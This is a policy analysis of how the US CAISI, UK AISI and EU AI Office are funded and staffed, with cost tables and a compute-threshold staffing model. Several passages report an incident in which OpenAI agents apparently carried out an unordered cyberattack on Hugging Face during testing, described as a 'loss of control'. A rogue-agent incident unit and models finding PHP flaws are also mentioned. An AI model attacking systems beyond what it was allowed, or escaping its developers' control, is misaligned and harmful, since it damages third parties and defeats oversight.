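| Young and Cantwell's bill | No sum in the centre's section | – | No date in the centre's section |

H.R. 9363, Lieu's bill and the June draft all require an annual report to Congress on the centre's budget and the "metrics" for judging its work. None requires those metrics to cover risk, so the centre could keep counting published reports. But the first activity H.R. 9363 lists for the centre is measuring the risks of AI systems. If the staff did that well, they might eventually produce the kind of estimate that the centre's budget request lacks.

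### A withdrawn amendment and a cyberattack

The House Science Committee took up H.R. 9363 on 25 June. Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, because the centre would have too many responsibilities for the lower sum. He then withdrew the amendment. Roll Call reported that he said it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required" and that he expected to have a better idea once the bill was ready for the House floor.

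The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill's progress. The senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, later said she would have supported the amendment. So the committee unanimously approved a number that its chairman and the bill's sponsor both thought too low. Obernolte was candid about the uncertainty. Members could have started from an estimate like IFP's, but they would still have had to decide which tasks they wanted CAISI to do.

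Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, appeared before the same committee in July. When Obernolte asked whether CAISI had enough resources, Kratsios replied that it could benefit from more. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he said that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to be able to recruit them for "tours of duty" in government.

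That problem may have more to do with pay rules than with the total budget. H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Department exempt up to 15 technical experts from normal federal pay rules and pay them as much as the Vice President earns. IFP's full-sized CAISI has about 148 technical and policy staff, so the exemption would cover only one in ten. Obernolte offered a second amendment in June to remove the cap. He withdrew that too, but the June draft has no cap.

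The day before the hearing, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Obernolte said this "loss of control" showed how urgent CAISI's mission was, and he repeated that the centre would need closer to $100 million a year.

The attack was good evidence that AI systems can do serious damage without anyone ordering it, but weaker evidence that CAISI needed a particular budget. The loss of control began inside OpenAI, and CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements and has no power to inspect how a company runs its own models. Obernolte did not explain which test a better-funded CAISI would have run or how the result would have stopped the attack.

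The incident supports the June draft better than H.R. 9363. Under the draft, developers would have to report a loss of control to the centre within 15 days of discovering it, and extra staff could investigate those reports. The duties in H.R. 9363 concern misuse, security flaws and threats to national or economic security. They are broad enough to include a loss of control, but the bill does not mention it.

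### Reasons to hold back

Support for a bigger CAISI extends well beyond AI safety groups. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, a free-market think tank's magazine, argues that the centre has the right focus but too little capacity. A committee still has good reasons to hesitate before multiplying the centre's budget by eight or ten.

CAISI might not be able to spend the money well. NIST planned to add only 34 positions in 2027, and at that rate building a staff of 184 would take several years. The centre also lost two directors in 2026. A committee could respond by raising the budget in steps. The June draft, unlike H.R. 9363, would instead let the centre keep unspent money for later years. Slow hiring is a reason to delay part of the $84 million, but it doesn't show that the eventual size is wrong.

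The centre's lack of legal authority is a more serious objection. H.R. 9363 would give the director no power to regulate, make rules or enforce anything. It would also bar governments at every level from using information a company gives the centre as a basis for regulating that company's related activities. These limits may make companies more willing to share their models. But if a developer ignored a dangerous flaw that CAISI had found, a budget five times larger would give CAISI no more power to act.

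Companies already hire outside evaluators, which is another reason for doubt. Young and Cantwell's Senate bill would require the Commerce Secretary to ensure "no duplication" between the centre's activities and those of relevant industries. Taken literally, this could stop CAISI from repeating a company's own safety test, although independent repeats are one of the main reasons to have a public tester. IFP accounts for some overlap by assigning few staff to general capability tests, which it thinks industry does well, but it still wants CAISI to run and review some of them as an independent check.

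Government testers can also do work that private firms can't. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said in November that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This is a strong argument for government testing of weapons and cyber risks, where the important details are often classified. But the argument is weaker for CAISI, because Gottheimer's bill would give those reviews to the National Security Agency (NSA).

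The hardest question is what CAISI is for. In January, Kratsios told Obernolte's committee that the centre should focus on standards, because NIST is good at them. In June, the President's executive order gave the classified testing of models' cyber abilities to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. At a July hearing, Kratsios argued that CAISI needed more resources to test models.

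Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director on 26 June, after reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing (Budd, 2026). He asked them to let CAISI work alongside the security agencies and publish where possible, but he did not ask for more money. He pointed out that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and that open findings help private researchers.

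Budd's letter suggests a sensible division of labour, in which the NSA handles secret work and CAISI publishes what it safely can. Until the administration settles on a division like this, a committee has no firm basis for choosing between $20 million and $100 million. For example, IFP's $13.7 million for monitoring and running evaluations might be too much if the NSA does most of the cyber testing.

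### Where the bills stood in December

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) does not seem to have published a cost estimate for H.R. 9363. An estimate would probably add little, because CBO normally assumes that Congress will appropriate whatever a bill authorises. The Senate bill names no sum for the centre, so CBO would have to work out more of the cost itself. CBO's *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) estimated that another of the House Science Committee's AI bills would cost $3 million over five years.

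By mid-September, none of the AI bills that the committee had approved over the summer had reached the House floor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan had split their draft into 11 bills to suit the committees that would consider them, and that Obernolte thought these could be recombined for a vote in December. The $100 million figure was still in circulation on 24 November, when the Russian newspaper report *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (Vedomosti, 2026) described a bill with that amount each year for CAISI. It said House Republicans hoped to pass the bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January.

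Recombining the bills could make CAISI's authorisation harder to pass. The June draft would also override many state laws on how companies build AI models, which Saxena describes as the part that draws the most opposition. Democrats who want to fund CAISI but keep the state laws can wait until January, when they will control both chambers. Sponsors will have to start again with any bill that has not passed by then. In early December, Lau and colleagues thought it was still unclear what form the new majority's AI legislation would take.

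The administration could give CAISI more money without a new law. IFP estimates that about 70 per cent of NIST's main research account is flexible, so the agency could move funds from other work to CAISI. For 2026, however, that would have gone against Congress's $10 million maximum. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Other agencies could lend staff or pay CAISI to run evaluations for them, but IFP doubts that this would cover even the $26 million version.

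## How the UK AI Security Institute obtained its budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does much the same work as CAISI with several times the budget, and its funding received far less legislative debate. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ministers announced its funding, and Parliament later approved it as part of DSIT's total. MPs do not vote on AISI's budget separately.

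### Ministers commit the money first

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became AISI. Foundation models are large general-purpose AI systems, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* justified the money mostly on the grounds of growth. Ministers cited research suggesting that wide adoption of these models could triple the growth rate of national productivity, and they planned to spend the money on AI infrastructure and on buying AI for public services. They presented safety mainly as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public.

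Two months later the government appointed the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. The government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, already described the £100 million as money "committed" in April. A written ministerial statement to Parliament later in 2023 said the government had announced the sum earlier that year. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, so the government had used an argument about growth to raise the first money for a body whose main job was safety testing.

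The table lists the main figures since then. AISI's planned budgets are for research, which the UK counts as capital spending.

| Date | Amount | Period | Capital or day-to-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023, taskforce announcement | £100 million | Not stated | Not stated |
| 2025–26 research allocations | £66 million | One year | Capital |
| June 2025, spending review | £240 million | Four years, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Capital |
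| 2025–26 budget after in-year changes | £69 million | One year | Capital |
| May 2026, Main Estimate | £60 million | First year of the £240 million | Capital |
| October 2026, Budget | £120 million extra | Not stated | Not stated |

The £240 million was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for promoting AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In its research plans, DSIT (2025) divided the sum into £60 million a year for four years, the smallest of the nine budgets it listed. According to a footnote, the money is to "maintain current operations".

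But £60 million a year would not quite do that, because it was £9 million less than AISI's final budget for 2025–26. At 2 per cent inflation, it would be worth about £56.5 million by the fourth year. In June 2025, the plan was for AISI to continue its existing work with slightly less money, while the systems it tested became more capable.

### Why a scientist's salary can count as capital

Research counts as capital because knowledge, like a building, keeps its value after the year the government pays for it. Salaries can count as capital too. The UK Space Agency's corporate staff costs, for example, did so until April 2026, when DSIT absorbed the agency and moved them to its administration budget.

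A request for research money has some advantages over a request for day-to-day money, which the Treasury calls resource spending. In its memorandum on the 2026–27 Main Estimate, DSIT (2026) puts its capital budget at £15.2 billion and its resource budget at £918 million. AISI's £60 million comes from the capital budget and is 0.4 per cent of it, whereas it would be 6.5 per cent of the resource budget. The spending review also set capital budgets for one year longer than resource budgets, to 2029–30. Money for AISI counts towards ministers' promise to spend £86 billion on research and development over four years. Under the fiscal rules in force at the time of the review, ministers could borrow for investment but had to cover day-to-day spending from revenue.

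One drawback is that if AISI's testing became routine, DSIT might have to pay for some of it from the much smaller resource budget. DSIT uses the Frascati definition of research, an international standard that covers creative and systematic work to increase knowledge and generally leaves out routine testing. Working out how to detect a new dangerous ability in a model clearly qualifies, but repeating the same check on later models may not, although it could protect people just as well. Computing costs can also change category. DSIT's 2026–27 figures include a £21.5 million switch from capital to resource for cloud computing, though DSIT does not link this to AISI.

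### One line near the end of a memorandum

The Estimates memorandum is the closest equivalent MPs have to NIST's budget justification. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published it on 14 May, six weeks after the financial year started (UK Parliament, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology Main Estimates Memoranda 2026-27*, 2026). Parliament covers this gap by voting departments an advance for the first months of each year.

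DSIT asks MPs to approve four spending totals and a cash limit. AISI appears near the end, in a table of research spending that the committee requested. DSIT warns that this table does not represent "a firm spending commitment". The table lists £60 million for AISI, 13 per cent less than the year before, and the only explanation is that the cut is "in line with the Spending Review settlement". DSIT does not say whether AISI would drop any tests.

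DSIT's memorandum to MPs did not include AISI's staff numbers or how it divided its money between pay, computing and grants, whereas members of Congress could look up the pay band of each of the 34 people CAISI wanted to hire. The committee pressed for more detail on research spending as a whole. DSIT replied in a letter, which the UK Parliament published, that divided the £86 billion into broad categories, the first of which was worth more than £14 billion. AISI's £240 million is about 0.3 per cent of the £86 billion.

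None of the performance measures in the memorandum is about AISI. DSIT places its safety work under an objective called "Technology You Can Trust" and judges progress by surveys of how many adults and how many children report seeing potentially harmful content online. AISI's work would be unlikely to affect the results of either survey, whether it helped stop a biological attack or did nothing all year.

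Parliament can examine the spending again after DSIT has spent the money. The National Audit Office audits the department's accounts and can investigate whether a programme gave value for money, and the Commons Public Accounts Committee can question officials about the auditors' findings. This scrutiny comes too late to inform the original decision, but it may improve the next request.

The UK process gave AISI a four-year plan before the first of those years began, whereas CAISI still did not know its budget two months into its financial year. That stability may matter to testers who could earn more at an AI company. The drawback is that Parliament has little say over the size of AISI's budget.

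### Another £120 million in October

The government reversed the cut five months after MPs read about it. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI several days before the Chancellor, John Healey, presented his Budget on 28 October. The press again had the figure before MPs heard it in the Budget speech.

HM Treasury does not say how many years the £120 million covers, though it gives a period for some smaller items in the same package, such as £23 million for the AI Economics Institute "over the next three years". AISI's future size depends heavily on how long the £120 million has to last. The table assumes that DSIT spreads the money evenly and keeps the existing £60 million a year.

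| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | AISI's annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | £180 million |
| Two years | £60 million | £120 million |
| Three years | £40 million | £100 million |

Three years would run to the end of the current capital budgets, so that may be the most likely reading. Any of the three readings would mean a large increase on a budget that DSIT had set to maintain AISI's current operations.

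HM Treasury justified the increase partly on economic grounds, arguing that Britain would benefit from AI only if its infrastructure and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. The Budget also contained a direct warning about danger: "The risks increase as AI becomes more capable and widely deployed" (quoted in Professional Security's *Budget comments*, 2026). The same Budget provided £40 million for a new unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

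Security incidents had made that argument easier to make. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the announcement to incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. It also reports that on 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The technology trade body techUK had also asked for more AISI funding before the Budget. Its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the increase a "welcome win" and described AISI as one of Britain's most credible contributions to AI internationally.

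The incidents were a good reason to think the danger was greater than ministers had assumed in 2025. But they do not explain why AISI should get £120 million rather than £50 million or £300 million, or why biosecurity should get £165 million and a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure £70 million. HM Treasury did not compare these programmes by how much risk each would remove.

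### What the Green Book asks for

The Treasury's method for such comparisons is in its Green Book, the guidance departments use to appraise a spending proposal before they commit money. Officials set out the problem, compare several options, including carrying on as before, and put a money value on costs and benefits where they can. A full business case also covers whether the department can afford the proposal, buy what it needs and manage the work.

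Under the Green Book, officials who cannot value a benefit in money should measure it in other units if possible, and otherwise describe it. They can also compare a version of the proposal that includes the benefit with a cheaper one that does not. For example, if a team studying how AI systems might escape human control added £10 million a year to AISI's costs, ministers would have to decide whether the team's work was worth that much, but they would not need to value a prevented disaster in pounds. The Green Book also recommends calculating switching values, which show how far an uncertain assumption would have to change before a different option became better. Break-even analysis is one form of this.

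DSIT could have compared the £60 million AISI with an institute twice the size and with a policy of relying on AI companies' own tests. Neither its research plans nor its Estimates memorandum contains such a comparison. Departments often keep business cases private, so officials may have made one that MPs did not see.

In the research plans, DSIT estimates that each pound spent on public research generates £8 of net benefits in the long run. At that rate, AISI's £240 million would produce £1.9 billion, but this is a poor estimate of AISI's value because the £8 is an average for research across the economy, much of which leads to new products and more productive firms. AISI's work is meant to prevent harm, and the harm it prevents could be worth far more than £1.9 billion or almost nothing.

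### How the National Risk Register would score the danger

The National Risk Register is the government's public list of emergencies that could seriously harm the UK, such as a pandemic or the failure of the electricity grid. For each one, officials describe a reasonable worst case and estimate its likelihood and impact. The likelihood estimate covers the next two years for deliberate attacks and the next five for accidents and natural hazards, and falls into one of five bands, from below 0.2 per cent to above 25 per cent. Officials rate impact on a five-level scale based on deaths, economic cost, disruption to essential services and several other kinds of harm.

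This system helps the government decide which emergencies to prepare for, but it is too coarse to show what most programmes achieve. One likelihood band runs from 5 to 25 per cent, so a programme that cut the chance of a disaster from 20 to 10 per cent would leave the score unchanged. The top impact level starts at about 1,000 deaths, so a disaster that killed two million people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed two thousand.

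The 2023 National Risk Register classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running problem that can make many different emergencies more likely or more severe, and gave it no score of its own. Officials could still have asked how much AISI's work would lower the scores for cyber, chemical and biological attacks, but DSIT did not use the register in this way in its research plans or its Estimates memorandum.

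DSIT scores the risks to its own work in a similar way in its annual report for 2025–26. The ten principal risks it lists include the sudden closure of a research university and long outages of public websites, but none is about the dangers of advanced AI (DSIT, 2026). The colour ratings are also coarse. DSIT considers trouble from geopolitical conditions "unlikely" and a failure of research security "possible", but rates both amber-red because the impact of either would be high. A programme that moved a risk from "possible" to "unlikely" might therefore not change its colour rating.

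In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked DSIT how adequate current risk modelling was for frontier AI. The minister Kanishka Narayan began his reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by saying that the government had set up AISI to deepen its understanding of these risks. That is a fair reason to fund a research institute, but it makes the usual kind of appraisal difficult. Ministers would need an estimate of the risks to judge how much AISI is worth, and they are relying largely on AISI for the research behind that estimate.

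### The evidence AISI offers

In the annual report, DSIT calls AISI the world's leading government capability for AI safety and security research. The table sorts DSIT's evidence for that claim. It also includes Transformer's reporting that AI companies credit AISI, in their safety documents, with finding vulnerabilities.

| Evidence | What it measures | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 technical staff | Input | What the staff achieve |
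| Access agreements with the major developers | Input | Whether AISI gets enough access, early enough |
| More than 30 advanced models tested | Output | Whether anyone changed a model as a result |
| The *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Output | Whether the report changed any decisions |
| Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models | Output | How many other testers use it, and what they find |
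| Vulnerabilities that developers credit to AISI | Close to an outcome | Whether developers fixed them, and whether someone else would have found them |

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the only AISI achievement that DSIT describes in any detail in its performance analysis. The report covers what the most advanced AI systems can do in fields such as cyber security, chemistry and biology. Evidence that models are becoming more dangerous strengthens the case for a testing institute but does not show that the institute is reducing the danger.

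DSIT can be more precise about the outcomes of other programmes. Consult, an AI tool that analyses responses to public consultations, saved £200,000 and 2,418 staff hours on three consultations. These savings are small, but DSIT could measure them because it knew how long the work took without the tool, and it has no such baseline for AISI.

The vulnerabilities are probably the best evidence available. A developer that credits AISI with finding a flaw has at least read the findings, and it can fix the flaw before criminals use it. But companies choose what to disclose, and they may want to advertise that a government has tested their product. As with CAISI, a yearly count of the serious flaws that developers fixed would be stronger evidence, and DSIT could publish one without describing the flaws.

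Which institute looks better can depend on the measure. CAISI looks like better value on model assessments, with more than 40 to AISI's 30 or more, on a fraction of the budget. But AISI is credited with many more vulnerabilities in the companies' safety documents. AISI may test each model more thoroughly, or the two may count their tests differently. A legislature that allocated money by number of tests could easily favor the less useful institute.

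AISI may also do some good by influencing the rest of government. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers. But according to Transformer, it feeds its findings into regulators' work and collaborates with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI. These links make it more likely that someone will act on its warnings, but DSIT does not give an example of a decision that AISI's work changed.

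### Six times CAISI's budget, or eight

Supporters of a bigger CAISI often point to AISI, but press reports differ on how much more funding AISI has. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. A few months later, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. Neither article gives the AISI budget figure it used.

The two reports probably use different budgets for both CAISI and AISI. Transformer's $15 million for CAISI includes loan money, while the Associated Press counts only the $10 million from Congress. AISI's budget also fell between 2025–26 and 2026–27. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives £120 million as $161 million, and converting the official figures at that rate produces both reports' ratios.

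| Report | Likely AISI figure | CAISI figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | £66 million for 2025–26, about $89 million | $15 million | 5.9 |
| ABC News | £60 million for 2026–27, about $81 million | $10 million | 8.1 |

Both ratios are therefore reasonable, but both could soon be out of date. If Congress gave CAISI the $27 million the administration requested, AISI's £60 million would be only three times as much. If AISI's budget then rose to £100 million a year, it would be about five times CAISI's. The figures cover only AISI's research budget, so any other money DSIT spends on AISI would make the difference larger.

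According to Transformer, AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. The gap in their budgets is larger, so AISI may have up to twice as much money per person. The difference could reflect higher pay, more computing or more grants to outside researchers, but DSIT's Estimates memorandum does not include a breakdown. An American legislator who wanted to match AISI could copy its total budget, but could not tell from the memorandum how to spend it.

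## EU AI Office posts and the training-compute threshold

The EU's AI Office has legal powers that CAISI and the UK institute lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, also called foundation models. It can also test the models itself and order the companies to reduce risks. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

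The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI models apply mainly to those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the number of staff the AI Office needs depends partly on how many models exceed that threshold.

### How the Commission turns posts into money

The Commission's financial statement is a long standard form. Officials enter the yearly posts and spending, the law's objectives, the indicators for judging it, the budget lines that would fund it, and how much of the work existing staff could take on. The form also has a box for "expected result(s) and impact", which officials can fill in without giving any figures.

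Officials cost the posts by multiplying the number of staff by an average annual cost. For a new EU anti-money-laundering authority, the Commission used €152,000 for a temporary agent and €82,000 for a contract agent, a cheaper category of staff (EU Monitor, *Annexes to COM(2021)421*, 2021). Both averages included €25,000 for buildings, IT and similar costs. The Commission budgeted for only six months' work from most recruits in their first year, similar to NIST's deduction for "lapse".

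### Ten posts for the original AI Act

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it estimated that the EU institutions would need ten posts, according to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)206* (2021). Five were for Commission staff, who would prepare 13 to 16 meetings, draft reports, work on future changes to the list of high-risk uses and keep in touch with national authorities. The other five were for the European Data Protection Supervisor, who would oversee AI systems that the EU institutions developed. The Commission based its estimate for the Supervisor on "past experience".

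The ten posts would cost €152,000 each per year, or €1.52 million together. The total over five years would be €9.85 million, including €1 million for a database and €1 million for meetings.

This estimate was modest because the proposal left most enforcement to national authorities and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added those rules during the negotiations, after ChatGPT had come out, and made the Commission responsible for enforcing them. The 2021 figures therefore leave out the part of the Act that now needs the most specialised staff.

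### Fifty-three posts for the omnibus, 38 of them new

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act and delay some of its rules. The omnibus would also expand the AI Office's duties. The office would supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. It would also run a sandbox, a supervised environment where companies can test AI systems before selling them.

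The Commission estimated that this would take 53 FTE. The breakdown is in the proposal published by the Council of the EU.

| Staff for the omnibus | Already at the Commission | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Contract agents and other external staff | 10 | 38 | 48 |
| All staff | 15 | 38 | 53 |

The Commission explains where it would find the 15 existing staff. For example, three would set up the sandbox and two would manage IT tools. But it does not explain how it arrived at 53. It lists many tasks, from examining source code to handling serious incidents, but does not estimate how many AI systems the office would supervise or how long each would take. The 2021 estimate was easier to check, because a member of Parliament could at least ask whether five people were enough for 16 meetings and the related paperwork.

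The 53 posts would cost €11.855 million over 2026 and 2027, counting the external staff for only half of 2026. In a full year, the five officials cost €188,000 each and the 48 external staff about €101,000 each. The total includes 15 people the Commission already employs. The 38 new recruits would cost about €3.8 million a year, plus some administrative expenses. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* incorrectly reported all 53 as additional hires.

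None of this would require a larger EU budget. The Commission planned to take most of the money from the Digital Europe Programme, which funds the development and use of digital technology, including AI. It argued that the changes would contribute to one of the programme's aims, "accelerating AI development and deployment in Europe". British ministers had made a similar argument about growth for their AI taskforce in 2023. Moving money within a programme avoids a fight over new funds, but makes supervisors compete with AI projects for the same budget.

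The omnibus work would cost about €146,000 per FTE in 2027, far less than the $642,000 per FTE in NIST's request for CAISI, which included contracts and equipment. The Commission allowed only €500,000 a year for operations and listed nothing for computing power, although the office might need a lot of it to test AI systems thoroughly.

The Commission proposed two performance indicators: the number of AI systems under the office's supervision and the number of companies that ask to use the sandbox. The first measures workload, so it would rise whenever companies launched more products, even if the office never examined them. CAISI, by contrast, has to do some work to raise its count of published reports. Under expected results, the Commission mentions only benefits to AI providers, such as avoiding duplicate procedures and costs.

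Parliament and the Council agreed on the omnibus on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved the deal on 16 June, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). At the end of July, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was taking on 38 more people. These are probably the 38 posts from the financial statement, though AP does not link the two. If so, the Commission asked for them mainly to supervise AI systems, so the team that examines the most capable models may not gain much.

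### How many people enforce the rules

The AI Office is already far bigger than planned in 2021. In early 2024 the Commission wanted about 100 staff, funded by reallocating money within the Digital Europe budget. France was uneasy about the timing because the EU had not yet formally agreed the Act (Euronews, 2024). By May the plan was for more than 140 staff (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*).

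Hiring took longer than planned. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had just over 125 staff in 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year, for a total of about 160. In 2026, a few months before the enforcement powers took effect, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in reply to a question from the Polish MEP Piotr Müller that the office had more than 140 staff. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*, Virkkunen said that more than 40 of them were in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds.

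Other counts of the people working on the most powerful models are slightly lower. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36. The Swedish article *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS) quotes a researcher's estimate of about 35, and a Commission official's figure of about 145 for the whole office. The counts may differ because some include support staff or people who also have other duties. By any of these counts, only a quarter to a third of the office works on the models that worry safety researchers most.

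The rest of the staff have other jobs. The European Commission lists six units, including one for excellence in AI and robotics. An opinion article in the European Business Review complained that the headline staff count also covers international coordination and AI for social good. It pointed out that Virkkunen had promised 200 people to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

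The German MEP Axel Voss wanted at least 200 people in the AI Office's compliance and safety units alone, according to Transformer. That would be more than the whole office has now. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and the researcher in Dagens PS thought the office would probably need more than 150.

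Approving more posts would not guarantee that the office could fill them. In 2025 the safety unit still had no permanent head, and the office had not filled the job of lead scientific adviser months after applications closed. Dagens PS blames the EU's rigid pay scales, which compete badly with salaries at AI companies. A committee that wanted faster results might do better to let the office raise its specialists' pay than to approve another 50 contract agents.

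Some of the office's work has little to do with the compute threshold. In late August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information. One set, about the safety and security of models, went to developers including some of the most advanced. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The duty to publish a summary applies to general-purpose models both above and below the 10^25 threshold.

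In the autumn, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Voss still said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). But the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the attack began during such testing, so a safety unit of 200 people would have faced the same legal limit.

### From computation to the number of models

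The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". The provider must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, and AI Office staff have to check that it does.

A simple formula gives a good estimate of the computation used to train most language models:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

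Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 3.6 times the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters and the same training data would need 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

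If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only the parameters used. V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek whose abilities surprised many people in the industry, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation used in AI, had identified more than 30 models above the threshold by June 2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many there would be by the end of 2028. They projected how much computation developers would use for training each year and divided it among large and small models based on past patterns.

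| Threshold | Models above it by the end of 2028 (90% interval) |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 |

In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI used trends among notable models to forecast about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. This is roughly consistent with Kumar and Manning's range for 2028. Both forecasts depend on developers continuing to spend much more on training each year. They also count models worldwide, including some that developers might not offer in the EU.

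### From models to posts

The staffing calculation depends on the number of new models each year. If about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that another 73 to 276 will pass it over the following three and a half years, or 21 to 79 a year. Very few models had passed 10^26 FLOP by mid-2025, so the forecast for that threshold implies about 13 to 42 new models a year.

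The staff time each model takes is much less certain. The table below uses two assumptions, neither of which comes from the Commission. Six staff-months might be enough to read a company's safety documents, ask questions and run some standard tests. Two staff-years might be enough for an independent evaluation with newly designed tests.

| Threshold | New models a year | Posts at 6 staff-months per model | Posts at 24 staff-months per model |
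|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 21–79 | 10–39 | 42–158 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 13–42 | 6–21 | 26–85 |

At six staff-months per model, the present safety unit could barely cover the highest forecast, even if its staff did nothing else. At 24 staff-months per model, the highest forecast would require 158 posts, close to the number Pour Demain recommended for 2030. The 24-month estimate seems reasonable. If 100 of the UK institute's technical staff had spent a quarter of their time on tests for two years, each of the 30 or so models it has tested would have received about 20 staff-months of work.

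Raising the threshold tenfold cuts the number of posts by only about 40 to 50 per cent, because developers keep training larger models, many of which would also pass the higher threshold. The depth of each evaluation has a larger effect. Increasing it from six staff-months to 24 quadruples the number of posts. Before debating the threshold, a budget committee would do well to ask how thoroughly the office plans to examine each model.

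The savings from a higher threshold would also be small. At six staff-months per model, raising it to 10^26 would save between 4 and 18 posts, or roughly €0.6 million to €2.7 million a year at the omnibus average of €146,000 per FTE. AI companies could save more, because they have their own duties for each model above the threshold.

The table probably overstates the work in one respect. Companies often release several versions of a model, and the office can review a company's safety procedures once and then concentrate on what has changed. Ten companies with five models each would therefore take less work than 50 companies with one each. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk, wanted the office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models.

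A threshold that rises with the largest training run would make staffing easier to plan. Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models would come within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, and their median was 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. At six staff-months per model, those would need only seven or eight posts. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon could fall below this threshold when a competitor trains another model with 20 times the compute, even though the first is no safer than before.

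### Is training computation a good stand-in for risk?

Regulators favor training computation mainly because developers can estimate it before training starts, while tests of dangerous abilities require a model to test. Under the Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.

Training compute is also easy to check. A company with 16,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about 65 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model in the example. An official with the company's electricity bills and cloud contracts could tell whether a claim of 10^24 FLOP was plausible without running the model.

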